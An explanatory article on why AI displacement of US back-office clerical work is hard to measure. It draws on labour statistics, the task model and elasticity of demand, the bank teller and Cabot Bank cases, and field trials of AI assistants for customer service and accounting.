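# Measuring invisible AI displacement of white-collar back-office work

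## What back-office work is and how its jobs disappear uncounted

Back-office work is the administrative and clerical work that keeps an organisation running: bookkeeping, payroll, billing, claims processing, data entry and, in the broad sense, customer service. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now read an invoice, answer a customer's question or sort an insurance claim, and many economists worry that it will take jobs in these fields. Whether it has done so is hard to measure, because an employer who needs fewer clerks can often wait until some of them leave, so there is no layoff to count and nobody records a reason. Economists had a similar problem after 2000, when employers moved office work abroad and official statistics could not show how much of it had gone.

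### Who does the work

The official US category closest to back-office work is "office and administrative support", the largest of the 22 major groups of jobs in the government's yearly employer survey. Molly Kinder, in *The Invisible Disruption*, puts this workforce at nearly 19 million people. Kinder is a former Brookings Institution researcher who has spent two years studying these jobs.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes three counts for this group, and they differ by up to three million. The widest covers all jobs, including those of the self-employed. *Employment by major occupational group* gives 19.3 million for 2024, and the later figures in *Employment Projections* (2026) imply about 18.8 million for 2025. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers, omits the self-employed, private households and most farms. Its count in *Occupational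 Employment and Wages* (2026) is 17.75 million jobs for May 2025, or 11.4 per cent of the total; the next largest group has 8.8 per cent. The lowest count is of people rather than jobs, and comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* gives 16.2 million for the third quarter of 2026, down from 16.5 million a year earlier. Kinder's figure is therefore about right for jobs but too high for people.

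None of the three counts fits back-office work exactly. The group includes about 2.3 million postal workers, couriers, dispatchers, shipping clerks and similar workers, and without them the employer count drops to about 15.5 million. It also excludes some work that most people would call back-office, such as that of the 324,000 claims adjusters and examiners the Bureau classifies under business and financial operations.

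The job counts and pay below are for May 2025 and come from employers' reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures on workers' sex and age are 2025 averages from households' reports to the bureau.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median hourly pay | Women | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $21.53 | 64.8% | 37.0 |
| General office clerks | 2,464,940 | $21.64 | 80.5% | 41.8 |
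| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,706,790 | $22.86 | 91.9% | 47.9 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | $24.36 | 82.7% | 49.8 |
| Billing and posting clerks | 404,060 | $23.32 | 84.5% | 45.8 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 214,260 | $23.67 | 79.4% | 42.1 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 153,140 | $28.01 | 82.2% | 46.3 |
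| Data entry keyers | 127,080 | $19.88 | 70.4% | 42.8 |
| Whole group | 17,753,430 | $22.81 | 70.5% | 42.4 |

The two surveys give very different counts for some occupations. Employers reported 961,610 medical secretaries, while households reported about 103,000. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in job labels, since someone a clinic lists as a medical secretary may tell an interviewer they are a receptionist.

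Median pay for the group was $47,450 a year in May 2025, slightly below the $50,980 for all US occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a high school diploma as the usual entry requirement for most of these jobs, and by Kinder's figures just under 60 per cent of the workers in 2023 had a high school diploma or a year of college without a degree. Kinder compares these jobs with the other work open to the same people. A bookkeeper sits, works regular weekday hours and can move up on experience, while a cashier earns about $32,000, stands all day and often learns of the next week's shifts at the last minute.

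About 25 per cent of workers in this group are 55 or over, according to the household survey, hardly more than the 23 per cent among all employed people. Kinder's essay puts the share over 55 at nearly 40 per cent, which is right for bookkeeping clerks alone. The difference matters because an occupation with many people near retirement can shrink quickly without anyone being dismissed. Women rely on these jobs more than men do. The group accounted for 15.1 per cent of all employed women in 2025 and 5.6 per cent of employed men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

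### A long decline and an "invisible disruption"

Clerical work has been shrinking for half a century. Around 1970 nearly a third of working women held clerical jobs, and by 2023 that share had halved, Kinder reports. Switchboard operators, stenographers and typing pools nearly disappeared. Word processors displaced typists, and spreadsheets and accounting software displaced bookkeepers, according to *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Over the same decades customer service grew from almost nothing to nearly three million jobs, which offset part of the loss. Many women went to college and into better-paid professions. Those who did not more often took jobs in shops, hotels and health care, where the work is harder on the body and pays poorly. Clerical jobs fell from 11.8 per cent of US jobs in May 2024 to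 11.4 per cent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because clerical employment was already falling, a further drop is not by itself evidence of AI displacement.

Kinder calls the present change invisible for several reasons. Few people outside an office see these jobs. Clerical jobs disappear one at a time in offices everywhere, whereas a factory closure hurts one town all at once. Clerical employment has been falling for a long time, so a further fall does not look like news. The workers also have almost no one to speak for them. When Kinder looked for clerical workers to interview, no union or advocacy group could provide introductions, and Kinder eventually found them through a general research-recruiting website.

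Kinder predicts that AI could do to women without degrees what the loss of manufacturing did to men. Kinder argues that AI threatens two of the routes by which women escaped the earlier decline, customer service and college-level office work, and leaves only health care. Official projections lend some support to the claim about customer service. The Bureau expects employment in that field to fall by 5 per cent, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, TechInformed reported. The Times story more cautiously describes the prospect as a fear rather than a forecast. In it, Eliza Forsythe, a University of Illinois economist who has studied earlier office automation, warns against looking only at the jobs lost and not at those that new technology creates. Kinder's essay documents who the workers are and what happened to their predecessors, but it doesn't count the jobs AI has already taken.

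The claim about invisibility is better supported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the group will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or about 75,000 a year, more than any other group. It also expects about 1.7 million openings a year in the group, because so many people retire or change occupation. Employers could achieve the whole decline without layoffs by not filling about 4 per cent of the posts that fall vacant. The projection may well understate the losses, since the Bureau assumed that technology would advance at its historical pace. It had no data on how AI's effect on productivity would differ between industries.

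### Six ways for a job to go

A task is one activity within a job, such as matching an invoice to an order. An occupation is a category of jobs in official statistics, such as "payroll and timekeeping clerks". Because statisticians count jobs by occupation, AI can take over many of the tasks in a job before any official number changes.

Substitution is AI doing work that a person did or would have done, whether or not anyone loses a job. Displacement is when substitution leaves fewer people employed than there would otherwise have been. An office may have plenty of substitution and no displacement if the clerks turn to other work. How much displacement substitution causes depends on costs, demand and the tasks that remain. Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. The counterfactual is what employment would have been without AI, which economists can estimate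 but not observe.

A back-office job can go in at least six ways:

- The employer lays the worker off.
- A worker quits, retires or moves to another department, and the employer leaves the post empty.
- The employer cuts hours, so that the number of people stays the same while the amount of paid work falls.
- The employer ends a contract with a staffing agency or an outsourcing company, and the job disappears from that company's payroll.
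- A supplier abroad loses the work, and the lost job belongs to another country's statistics.
- A growing firm never creates a job that it would otherwise have created. Nobody ever held that job, so nobody lost it.

Layoff counts can include a job that disappears in the first way, but even then the employer may not give AI as the reason.

### Ten clerks become seven

A hypothetical wholesaler has ten accounts-payable clerks, who check suppliers' invoices against orders and approve payment. The firm installs software with an AI component that reads each invoice, matches it to the order and passes only the odd cases to a person. Four months later one clerk retires. In the autumn another leaves for a better-paid job with a competitor, and the following spring a third moves to the purchasing department. Each time, the manager finds that the remaining clerks can cope and does not fill the post.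 After two years there are seven clerks, and the manager can truthfully say that the firm has let no one go. The firm has also stopped sending its month-end overflow to a contractor in Manila, where the work had kept one person busy.

The main sources of data would pick up different pieces of this.

| Source | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Layoff notices and layoff counts | Nothing |
| CPS (households) | Nothing, unless one of the three is in the sample; then one person retired, one still employed, or one in a new occupation |
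| OEWS (employers) | Ten clerks or seven, depending on when the firm's turn came |
| Payroll records | Two people gone and one with a new job title, with no link to the software |
| Job advertisements | Three advertisements that never appear |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of firms | That the firm uses AI, if the person answering thinks of the invoice software as AI |
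| Trade statistics | At most, slightly smaller purchases of services from abroad |

The employer survey comes closest, because it covers occupations firm by firm, but it is slow to show changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics pools six half-yearly samples, so its May 2025 estimates still used employers' answers from November 2022. If the wholesaler answered just before it bought the software, its old ratio of clerks to other staff would keep affecting the national estimates for more than two years.

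Even complete records would not establish why the jobs disappeared. If the number of invoices rose by a tenth over the two years, the firm would have needed eleven clerks at the old pace of work, so AI displaced four jobs, although the office lost only three. If the firm had instead been about to buy ordinary matching software without AI, and would have managed with nine clerks, AI displaced two. The records would look the same in both cases because they don't show how many clerks the firm would have employed without AI.

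### Offshoring and the problem of definition

Offshoring means replacing work done in the home country with work done abroad, either by a foreign supplier or by the firm's own foreign branch. In the early 2000s it raised much the same worry about office jobs that AI raises now. *International Trade* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that federal data gave "limited insight" into offshoring.

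Offshored service jobs were hard to count partly because the term was loosely defined. GAO wrote that offshoring of services "generally refers to" an organisation's "purchase from other countries of services that it previously produced or purchased domestically". That describes common usage, but it leaves hard cases for anyone trying to count. An insurer that opens its own claims office overseas has arguably purchased nothing. A young company that puts its first call centre abroad never had a domestic one to replace, yet American workers may have missed out on those jobs. Even with perfect data, an analyst who includes such cases will reach a much larger total than one who leaves them out.

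"AI displacement" has the same fault, and the count for the wholesaler's office ranges from zero to five depending on the definition. It is zero if the term covers only layoffs that an employer blames on AI. The firm's own payroll is down by two people and its accounts-payable team by three. Compared with the eleven clerks that the extra invoices would have required, the loss is four, or five if the worker in Manila is included. Any of these losses may be too high a count if the software matches mostly by fixed rules and uses AI only to read scanned pages, since ordinary automation would then account for some of the loss. An economist who counts layoffs and one who compares employment with an estimated counterfactual could therefore disagree about this office without either having made a mistake.

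## Why automating tasks does not translate directly into lost jobs

Software took over most of the invoice matching in the hypothetical wholesaler's office, but the office still needed seven of its ten clerks. Economists explain gaps like this with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine depending on which is cheaper. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out an early version in 2003 to explain how computers had changed American work. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks, meaning those a programmer could spell out as rules, such as record-keeping and calculation, and made people more productive in tasks that called for judgement or persuasion. AI has moved that boundary, because a language model can read a badly scanned invoice or answer an angry email without anyone having written rules for it.

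Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built the idea into a model of the whole economy, in which automation shifts tasks from people to machines. But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and then want more labour for the tasks machines still can't do. New tasks also add work, such as dealing with the invoices that the software rejects. The model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. For a single occupation, much depends on how much more of the work customers want when it gets cheaper.

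### A formula for the work that remains

Imagine a payroll bureau that runs payrolls for other companies and has no costs except labour. AI takes over a share *s* of the labour time in each payroll run, at negligible cost. A run now needs 1 − *s* as much labour as before and costs 1 − *s* as much to produce, and the bureau passes the whole saving on to its customers. Their response depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* is constant, the number of runs grows by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Multiplying the labour in each run by the number of runs gives the labour the bureau needs, as a share of the old level:

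(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

With *s* = 0.3, the price falls by 30 per cent and the results are these.

| Price elasticity *e* | Change in payroll runs bought | Change in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −30% |
| 0.2 | +7% | −25% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

At *e* = 1, customers spend the same total as before, and since all of it pays for labour, employment doesn't change. Employment falls when *e* is below 1 and rises when it is above 1, although AI has taken over the same tasks in every row.

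In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen describes how power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weavers grew. For that to happen, cloth output must have risen more than fifty-fold.

The result depends most on *e*, and after that on how much of the labour saving reaches the price. Suppose wages are only half of the bureau's costs. Saving 30 per cent of the labour then cuts the price by 15 per cent, and at *e* = 1 employment falls by 18 per cent, whereas under the simple formula it would not change. At *e* = 1.5 it falls by 11 per cent instead of rising by 20, and *e* would have to be about 2.2 to keep employment unchanged. The results are the same if labour is the only cost but the bureau keeps half the saving as profit. A fee for the AI would also shrink the price cut. By ignoring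 these factors, the simple formula overestimates employment. It also leaves out new tasks and any gain in speed or accuracy that would attract customers at the old price, which leads it to underestimate employment. Finally, it measures hours of work, which an employer can't always turn into whole jobs.

### Why cheaper payroll need not mean more payroll

Few companies would pay their staff more often because payroll had become cheaper. The number of payslips depends on how many people a company employs and how often it pays them, and the number of invoices depends on how much it buys. Firms need this clerical work only because they employ people and buy things, and its cost is usually a very small part of what they spend on either.

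Suppose invoice processing accounts for one per cent of a wholesaler's costs and AI removes 30 per cent of that, cutting total costs by 0.3 per cent. Even if the wholesaler passes on the whole saving, and a one per cent price cut raises its sales by two per cent, sales and invoices rise by only 0.6 per cent. The elasticity of demand for invoice processing with respect to its cost is then about 0.02, and the firm needs almost 30 per cent less labour from its invoice clerks.

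The Bureau of Labor Statistics reasoned similarly when it projected that bookkeepers would lose 25,200 jobs between 2016 and 2026 because technology lets fewer of them do much more work. That projection was a forecaster's judgement, not a measurement of *e*, but it is hard to reconcile with strongly elastic demand.

Demand for some back-office work may respond more to lower costs. Companies now discourage customer service calls with long queues and short opening hours, and they might take more calls if each cost less to handle. A small business that has its books done once a year might want monthly accounts, and an insurer might examine claims that it now pays without reading. Any estimate of these increases would be guesswork.

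Elasticity also differs between a firm and its market. A payroll bureau that cuts its price can win customers from other bureaus and hire more staff, even though the total number of payslips in the country stays the same. An occupation can therefore shrink while the companies that use AI in it grow.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite bank tellers, an office occupation that survived the introduction of machines built to do its main task. American banks first installed cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Bessen reports that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling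 loans and other services, and their total number did not fall.

With 65 per cent as many tellers per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 per cent, by this rough arithmetic, so the new branches did not fully make up for the smaller staffs. Cheaper branches were also not the only reason for the expansion. Conversable Economist's blog post *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that many states relaxed their limits on branch banking in the 1980s and 1990s.

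The number of tellers displaced by ATMs depends on how many branches banks would have opened without them. If ATMs caused all the new branches, they displaced about 7 per cent of urban tellers. If banks would have opened the same branches anyway and staffed each with 20 people, ATMs displaced 35 per cent of the tellers who would otherwise have been employed. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, but a chart of teller employment cannot show where.

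The number of bank tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, but has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects a further loss of 44,700 by 2035. These figures imply a fall of over 40 per cent since 2010, though the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts it at nearly 30 per cent. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, according to Oks (2026), *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*.

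Oks attributes the decline to mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the tasks in a branch, which still needed people for the rest, but banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all. In the formula's terms, cash machines made each branch cheaper to run, while mobile banking reduced the number of branches people wanted at any price. Even a perfect estimate of *e* from 1988 to 2004 data would not have predicted the decline.

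Evidence on bank branches broadly fits this account. *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) found that the number of branches fell by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) traces closures mainly to a different cause: branches earn banks little where depositors readily move their money for better interest rates. These depositors also use digital banking more, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

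A comparable shift would occur in accounts payable if buyers' and suppliers' computers settled orders directly, without invoices. Clerks who had kept their jobs through years of better invoice software could then lose them.

### Whole clerks and mixed duties

The formula lets employment fall by any fraction, but a firm with one payroll clerk cannot employ 0.7 of a person without cutting the clerk's hours. If AI saves 30 per cent of clerical time, the volume of work stays the same, and the firm employs only full-time clerks, it still needs that clerk.

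| Clerks before | Work left, in clerks | Clerks the office keeps | Fall in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7 | 30% |

If every office in a country had one payroll clerk, software could save nearly a third of the country's payroll labour without eliminating any payroll jobs. The jobs might disappear later, all at once, when the software had improved enough for office managers to do the remaining work. Small firms might also outsource their payroll to a bureau, which could combine the remaining work from many firms into fewer full jobs.

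Meanwhile, other work fills the spare hours. Tellers kept their title when banks turned them into salespeople, and a payroll clerk with a free afternoon may start helping with recruitment. Neither change would appear in official counts of occupations. Work also moves between titles. Bessen notes that when companies automated their telephone systems, they needed fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists, who took over the operators' work of talking to callers. Counting only operators would therefore overstate the number of jobs lost.

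One remedy is to track the tasks themselves. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, is attempting this with researchers at Stanford (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work*). The team extracts work activities from millions of job advertisements, matches them to the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, and uses ADP's payroll data to put a wage on each task. The project was unfinished in May 2026. Richardson expects jobs to absorb neighbouring duties as AI removes the routine ones, which would make AI's effects even harder to see in counts of job titles.

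Tasks can also be hard to separate. A clerk who codes invoices learns from that work which supplier tends to bill twice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, economists who wrote a 2026 book on the subject, describing most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". The article's example is radiology. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Hospitals now have hundreds of AI imaging tools and too few radiologists. An ageing population explains part of the shortage, so the case doesn't prove that AI raised demand for radiologists, but it does show that AI can become good at a job's central task without eliminating the job.

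### What an exposure score leaves out

Many forecasts of job loss start from an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, University of Chicago economist Alex Imas argues that such a score cannot predict displacement without a measure of how demand responds to price. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until a new tool lets each make ten. The workers' exposure is the same whatever happens to demand, but the firm needs only one of them if buyers want no more calculators than before, and it hires more workers if lower prices bring in enough new buyers.

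Imas also objects that the usual scores add up tasks as if they were independent. Imas draws on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the value of a worker's output is the product of the quality of every task, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. Suppose a worker splits the day evenly among four tasks and AI takes over one, leaving a third more time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, those three together are worth (4/3)³, or about 2.4 times as much as before. The firm gains even if the AI does its task slightly less than half as well as the worker did, and the worker may become more valuable to the firm.

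This "focus effect" is probably weaker in the back office. Management consultants, one of Imas's examples, may well do better work for a client if they have more time for it, but spending another hour on a payslip that is already correct adds nothing.

Imas also points out that a firm has more to gain from automating the last task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because it can save the whole salary only when no tasks are left. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk than their scores imply, and Imas gives truck driving and warehouse work as examples. By the same reasoning, a data entry keyer would be at greater risk than a secretary with the same score. A reader commenting on the essay added that jobs with many linked tasks may look safe for years and then vanish quickly once little is left to automate.

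Imas's essay shows what a forecast needs but does not make one, because it supplies no elasticities. The objection also has less force for occupations where *e* is close to zero. The formula then reduces to 1 − *s*, so an accurate figure for the share of time AI saves would nearly predict the labour lost. If demand for payroll and invoice processing is as unresponsive as it looks, exposure could predict job losses there better than in most occupations, though it would still be a poor guide to when they will happen.

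### Tests on company data

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure substitution and the effects that offset it in the same firms. They used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from publicly traded US companies, covering the years up to 2023. Employees who build AI systems tend to describe that work on their profiles, so the researchers used a language model to extract more than a million distinct uses of AI from these descriptions. They then compared the wording of each use with about 20,000 task descriptions in the Department of Labor's catalogue, and counted a task as exposed to a use when the match ranked in the top 5 per cent.

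Companies did ask for less of the exposed work. Among tasks in the same occupation, firm and year, exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of about 2 per cent over five years in how often job advertisements mentioned the related skills. In advertisements for claims adjusters and examiners, mentions of skills linked to reviewing documents and investigating claims dropped steeply.

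In their model, whether an occupation shrinks depends on how its exposure to AI is spread across tasks. A customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks and leaves few others to switch to, while software that files expense reports takes over one task and frees the worker for the rest. The model therefore has separate terms for the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and for how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. A third term captures the firm's growth as AI makes it more productive.

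Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would mislead, because larger and more profitable companies adopt it first. The researchers needed a reason for adoption that was unrelated to a firm's prospects, so they used past recruiting. Some companies had long hired from universities whose graduates later went into AI work in large numbers, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt. State Street and BNY Mellon, for example, are similar financial firms that recruited from different sets of universities. The method assumes that hiring patterns from 2005 to 2009 affected later growth only through AI. The results were slightly weaker but still held when the team excluded the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and the high-tech industries.

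By this method, a one standard deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's employment within a firm by 10 to 16 per cent over five years. The same rise in concentration increased it by 7 to 9 per cent, and a one standard deviation rise in the firm's overall use of AI increased it by nearly 20 per cent. Simpler comparisons that did not use the recruiting data gave smaller effects in the same direction. The three effects combine to a modest net change for most occupations. The table shows the contributions for two groups that include back-office work, as percentage changes in employment over five years relative to the average occupation.

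| Source of the change | Office and administrative support | Business and financial |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of tasks | +3.1 | −9.8 |
| Concentration in a few tasks | −2.5 | +5.9 |
| Employer's use of AI | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Total | +1.0 | −2.2 |

The positive estimate for office workers is relative to other occupations. The method forces the total effect across occupations to zero, so it cannot show whether AI created clerical jobs or whether it raised or lowered employment overall. Clerks came out slightly ahead because the AI of those years was aimed more at the work of analysts and financial specialists. Generative AI, which is far better than earlier AI at reading and writing the documents that clerks handle, reached offices only at the very end of the period.

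The growth of AI-using firms is also hard to interpret. If they grew by taking customers from rivals, some of the jobs they added were offset by jobs lost elsewhere. The study is good evidence that AI substituted for labour in individual tasks while other effects hid much of the result. It doesn't show how large the hidden part would be for customer service or payroll today.

Three of the same researchers later worked with others to link Census Bureau surveys of firms' AI use to W-2 forms, the yearly wage statements that US employers file. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 10 per cent said their workforce had grown and 6 per cent that it had shrunk. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, pay in the most exposed occupations grew 2 to 3 per cent faster than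 colleagues' pay, and workers in those occupations were no more likely to suffer the sharp drop in earnings that the study uses as a sign of a layoff.

Outcomes were worse than average at firms that were cutting staff, where pay growth for exposed workers was about 6 to 7 percentage points lower two years after adoption. Most of these adoptions also predate generative AI. The study follows people who already had a job, so it would not count clerks whom firms never hired.

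## What studies inside offices show

Company data can show that a firm uses AI and that some of its jobs have gone, but not what managers did with the time the software saved. Researchers have to go into the office to learn that. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) did so in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, before today's AI existed. They followed two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, as the bank switched from handling paper cheques to handling pictures of them. Starting in April 1998, they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers over 15 months, watched each department at work for about ten hours, and collected the bank's own figures on productivity and pay.

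### Two floors of one bank

In 1994 Cabot Bank introduced cameras that photographed each cheque as it passed through a sorting machine, and software to read the amount. By 1999 the software could read the amount on about 57 per cent of cheques. The pictures mattered as much as the software, because a paper cheque can be in only one place at a time and some clerks had spent much of their day looking for the right one in a box.

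Deposit processing, on the ground floor, handled the 2.8 million cheques that customers paid in each day. Under the old system, a proof machine operator removed the staples, keyed in each amount, checked that the cheques matched the deposit slip and looked for the error if they didn't. Managers split up this job using a template from the equipment vendor. Some workers now only removed staples, others only keyed in the amounts the software couldn't read, and others only traced errors on screen.

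The department upstairs dealt with exceptions, the 3 per cent or so of cheques that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stopped payments and large cheques whose signatures had to be checked. Managers did the opposite there. Each clerk had specialised in one kind of exception, so three of them might search for the same cheque without knowing it. After holding focus groups with them, managers gave each clerk a block of customer accounts and responsibility for everything that went wrong in them. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs".

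| | Deposit processing (downstairs) | Exceptions processing (upstairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Task the computer took over | Reading legible amounts | Moving cheques between clerks |
| Change to the jobs | One broad job became three narrow ones | Several narrow jobs became one broad one |
| Staff for a fixed amount of work, before | 67 per million cheques (1988) | 650 per 65,000 exceptions (1994) |
| Staff for the same work, after | 53 (1998) | 470 (1996) |
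| Fall | 21% | 28% |
| Hourly pay before, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 to remove staples, $11.00 to trace errors, $10 plus a bonus to key amounts | $13.50 |

The same technology led to narrower jobs on one floor and broader, better-paid ones on the other. Both floors needed fewer people for the same work, but neither laid anyone off.

The new system saved roughly 40 jobs' worth of labour in Cabot Bank's downstairs cheque-processing department, even as the department grew from 67 workers in 1988 to 148 in 1998. The number of cheques nearly tripled over that period, and the bank would have needed about 188 workers if each had still handled as many cheques as in 1988. A headcount alone would have suggested that the technology created jobs. The extra cheques came from smaller banks that Cabot had bought, not from customers writing more cheques because processing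 had become cheaper. Other clerks had presumably processed those cheques before, and the study does not cover what happened to those clerks.

Upstairs, the bank cut 180 jobs through attrition. About 30 per cent of the clerks left each year, or about 195 people in a department of 650, so managers could make the whole cut by not replacing some of them. High school graduates had held almost all of the lost posts, and the bank's new recruiting methods favoured college graduates. A later acquisition brought in more exceptions and raised staff numbers again.

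It is harder to say how many of the 180 jobs the technology displaced. The first 120 went after the reorganisation but before the department got the imaging system, and only the last 60 went after the system arrived. On a strict count, computers displaced 60 clerks. But the managers had designed the new jobs with imaging in mind, and Autor and colleagues think the prospect of imaging may have made the reorganisation worthwhile. In that case the figure is closer to 180. Other banks installed the same systems and kept their narrow jobs, which suggests that much of the outcome depended on the managers' choices.

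The study also shows why the effects of AI may be hard to separate from those of offshoring. Once cheques were scanned, keyers could work anywhere. Another bank, Sun Trust, had already begun sending images from many sites to one keying centre outside Atlanta, and could as easily have sent them abroad. Autor and colleagues concluded that trade and technology are hard to treat as distinct causes of falling demand for less educated workers.

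### Assistants for customer service agents

Customer service has attracted the most research on generative AI in the back office, probably because companies record every chat. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions for a large American software company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant, built on an OpenAI GPT model, that suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

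Most of the rollout happened between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The vendor could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This allowed a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an agent's performance after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The vendor had trained the assistant to favour replies like those of top performers, so beginners probably picked up top performers' habits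 from it.

The company deployed this tool about two years before ChatGPT appeared. The tool could only advise a person, whereas newer systems can hold the whole conversation. The 15 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about what a call centre could save today.

Agents who resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour need 13 per cent fewer hours to resolve the same number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of contact centre agents leave each year. At that rate, an employer could cut 13 per cent of its agents in under three months by not replacing leavers. The researchers had no data on this company's overall demand for labour, so it is unknown whether it did so. They did find that newer agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, which would slow such a cut. Since 89 per cent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines,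 most of any job losses would not have appeared in American statistics.

Newer tools do not always bring bigger gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter overall. One reason is that they used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that full use would shorten chats by 4.1 per cent among agents who took up the tool.

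The work also differed. A chat at Alibaba lasted under eight minutes and followed standard procedures, while one at the software company took 40 minutes, much of it spent on diagnosis. Chat length is a poor measure of labour at Alibaba because agents handled two or three chats at once.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings when agents had the assistant, but 38 per cent still came back with the same problem within three days, a rate the assistant did not detectably change. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, customer satisfaction fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, so it may have interrupted a routine that already worked.

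### An AI agent that answers by itself

Alibaba later tested a system that dealt with customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-day trial in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on standard problems, took over when it failed, and answered all other chats. Workers in the control group answered all their chats themselves.

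The AI shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers returned with the same problem, but ratings for the chats it was allowed to handle fell substantially. When the AI could not solve a technical problem, a person could usually step in without loss of quality. When it escalated a chat because the customer was already annoyed, intervention worked less well, and the workers made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in earlier on their own judgement did better. The workers also gave more attention to the chats they still handled alone.

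At the time, the AI was eligible for less than 10 per cent of chats, and models have improved greatly since, so the trial is more useful for how it divided the work than for how much the AI could do. The workforce was also unusual because the agents were freelancers paid by the chat. If the AI took over half the chats, Alibaba could offer these workers fewer of them without laying anyone off.

### Accounting

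There is much less experimental evidence for the rest of the back office, and trials in claims, invoicing and payroll seem rare. The closest study is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, which combined a survey of 277 accountants with data from 79 small and mid-sized firms, supplied by a company that sells AI accounting software. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), accountants who adopted AI increased their weekly client support by 55 per cent and shifted about 8.5 per cent of their time from routine data entry to more valuable tasks.

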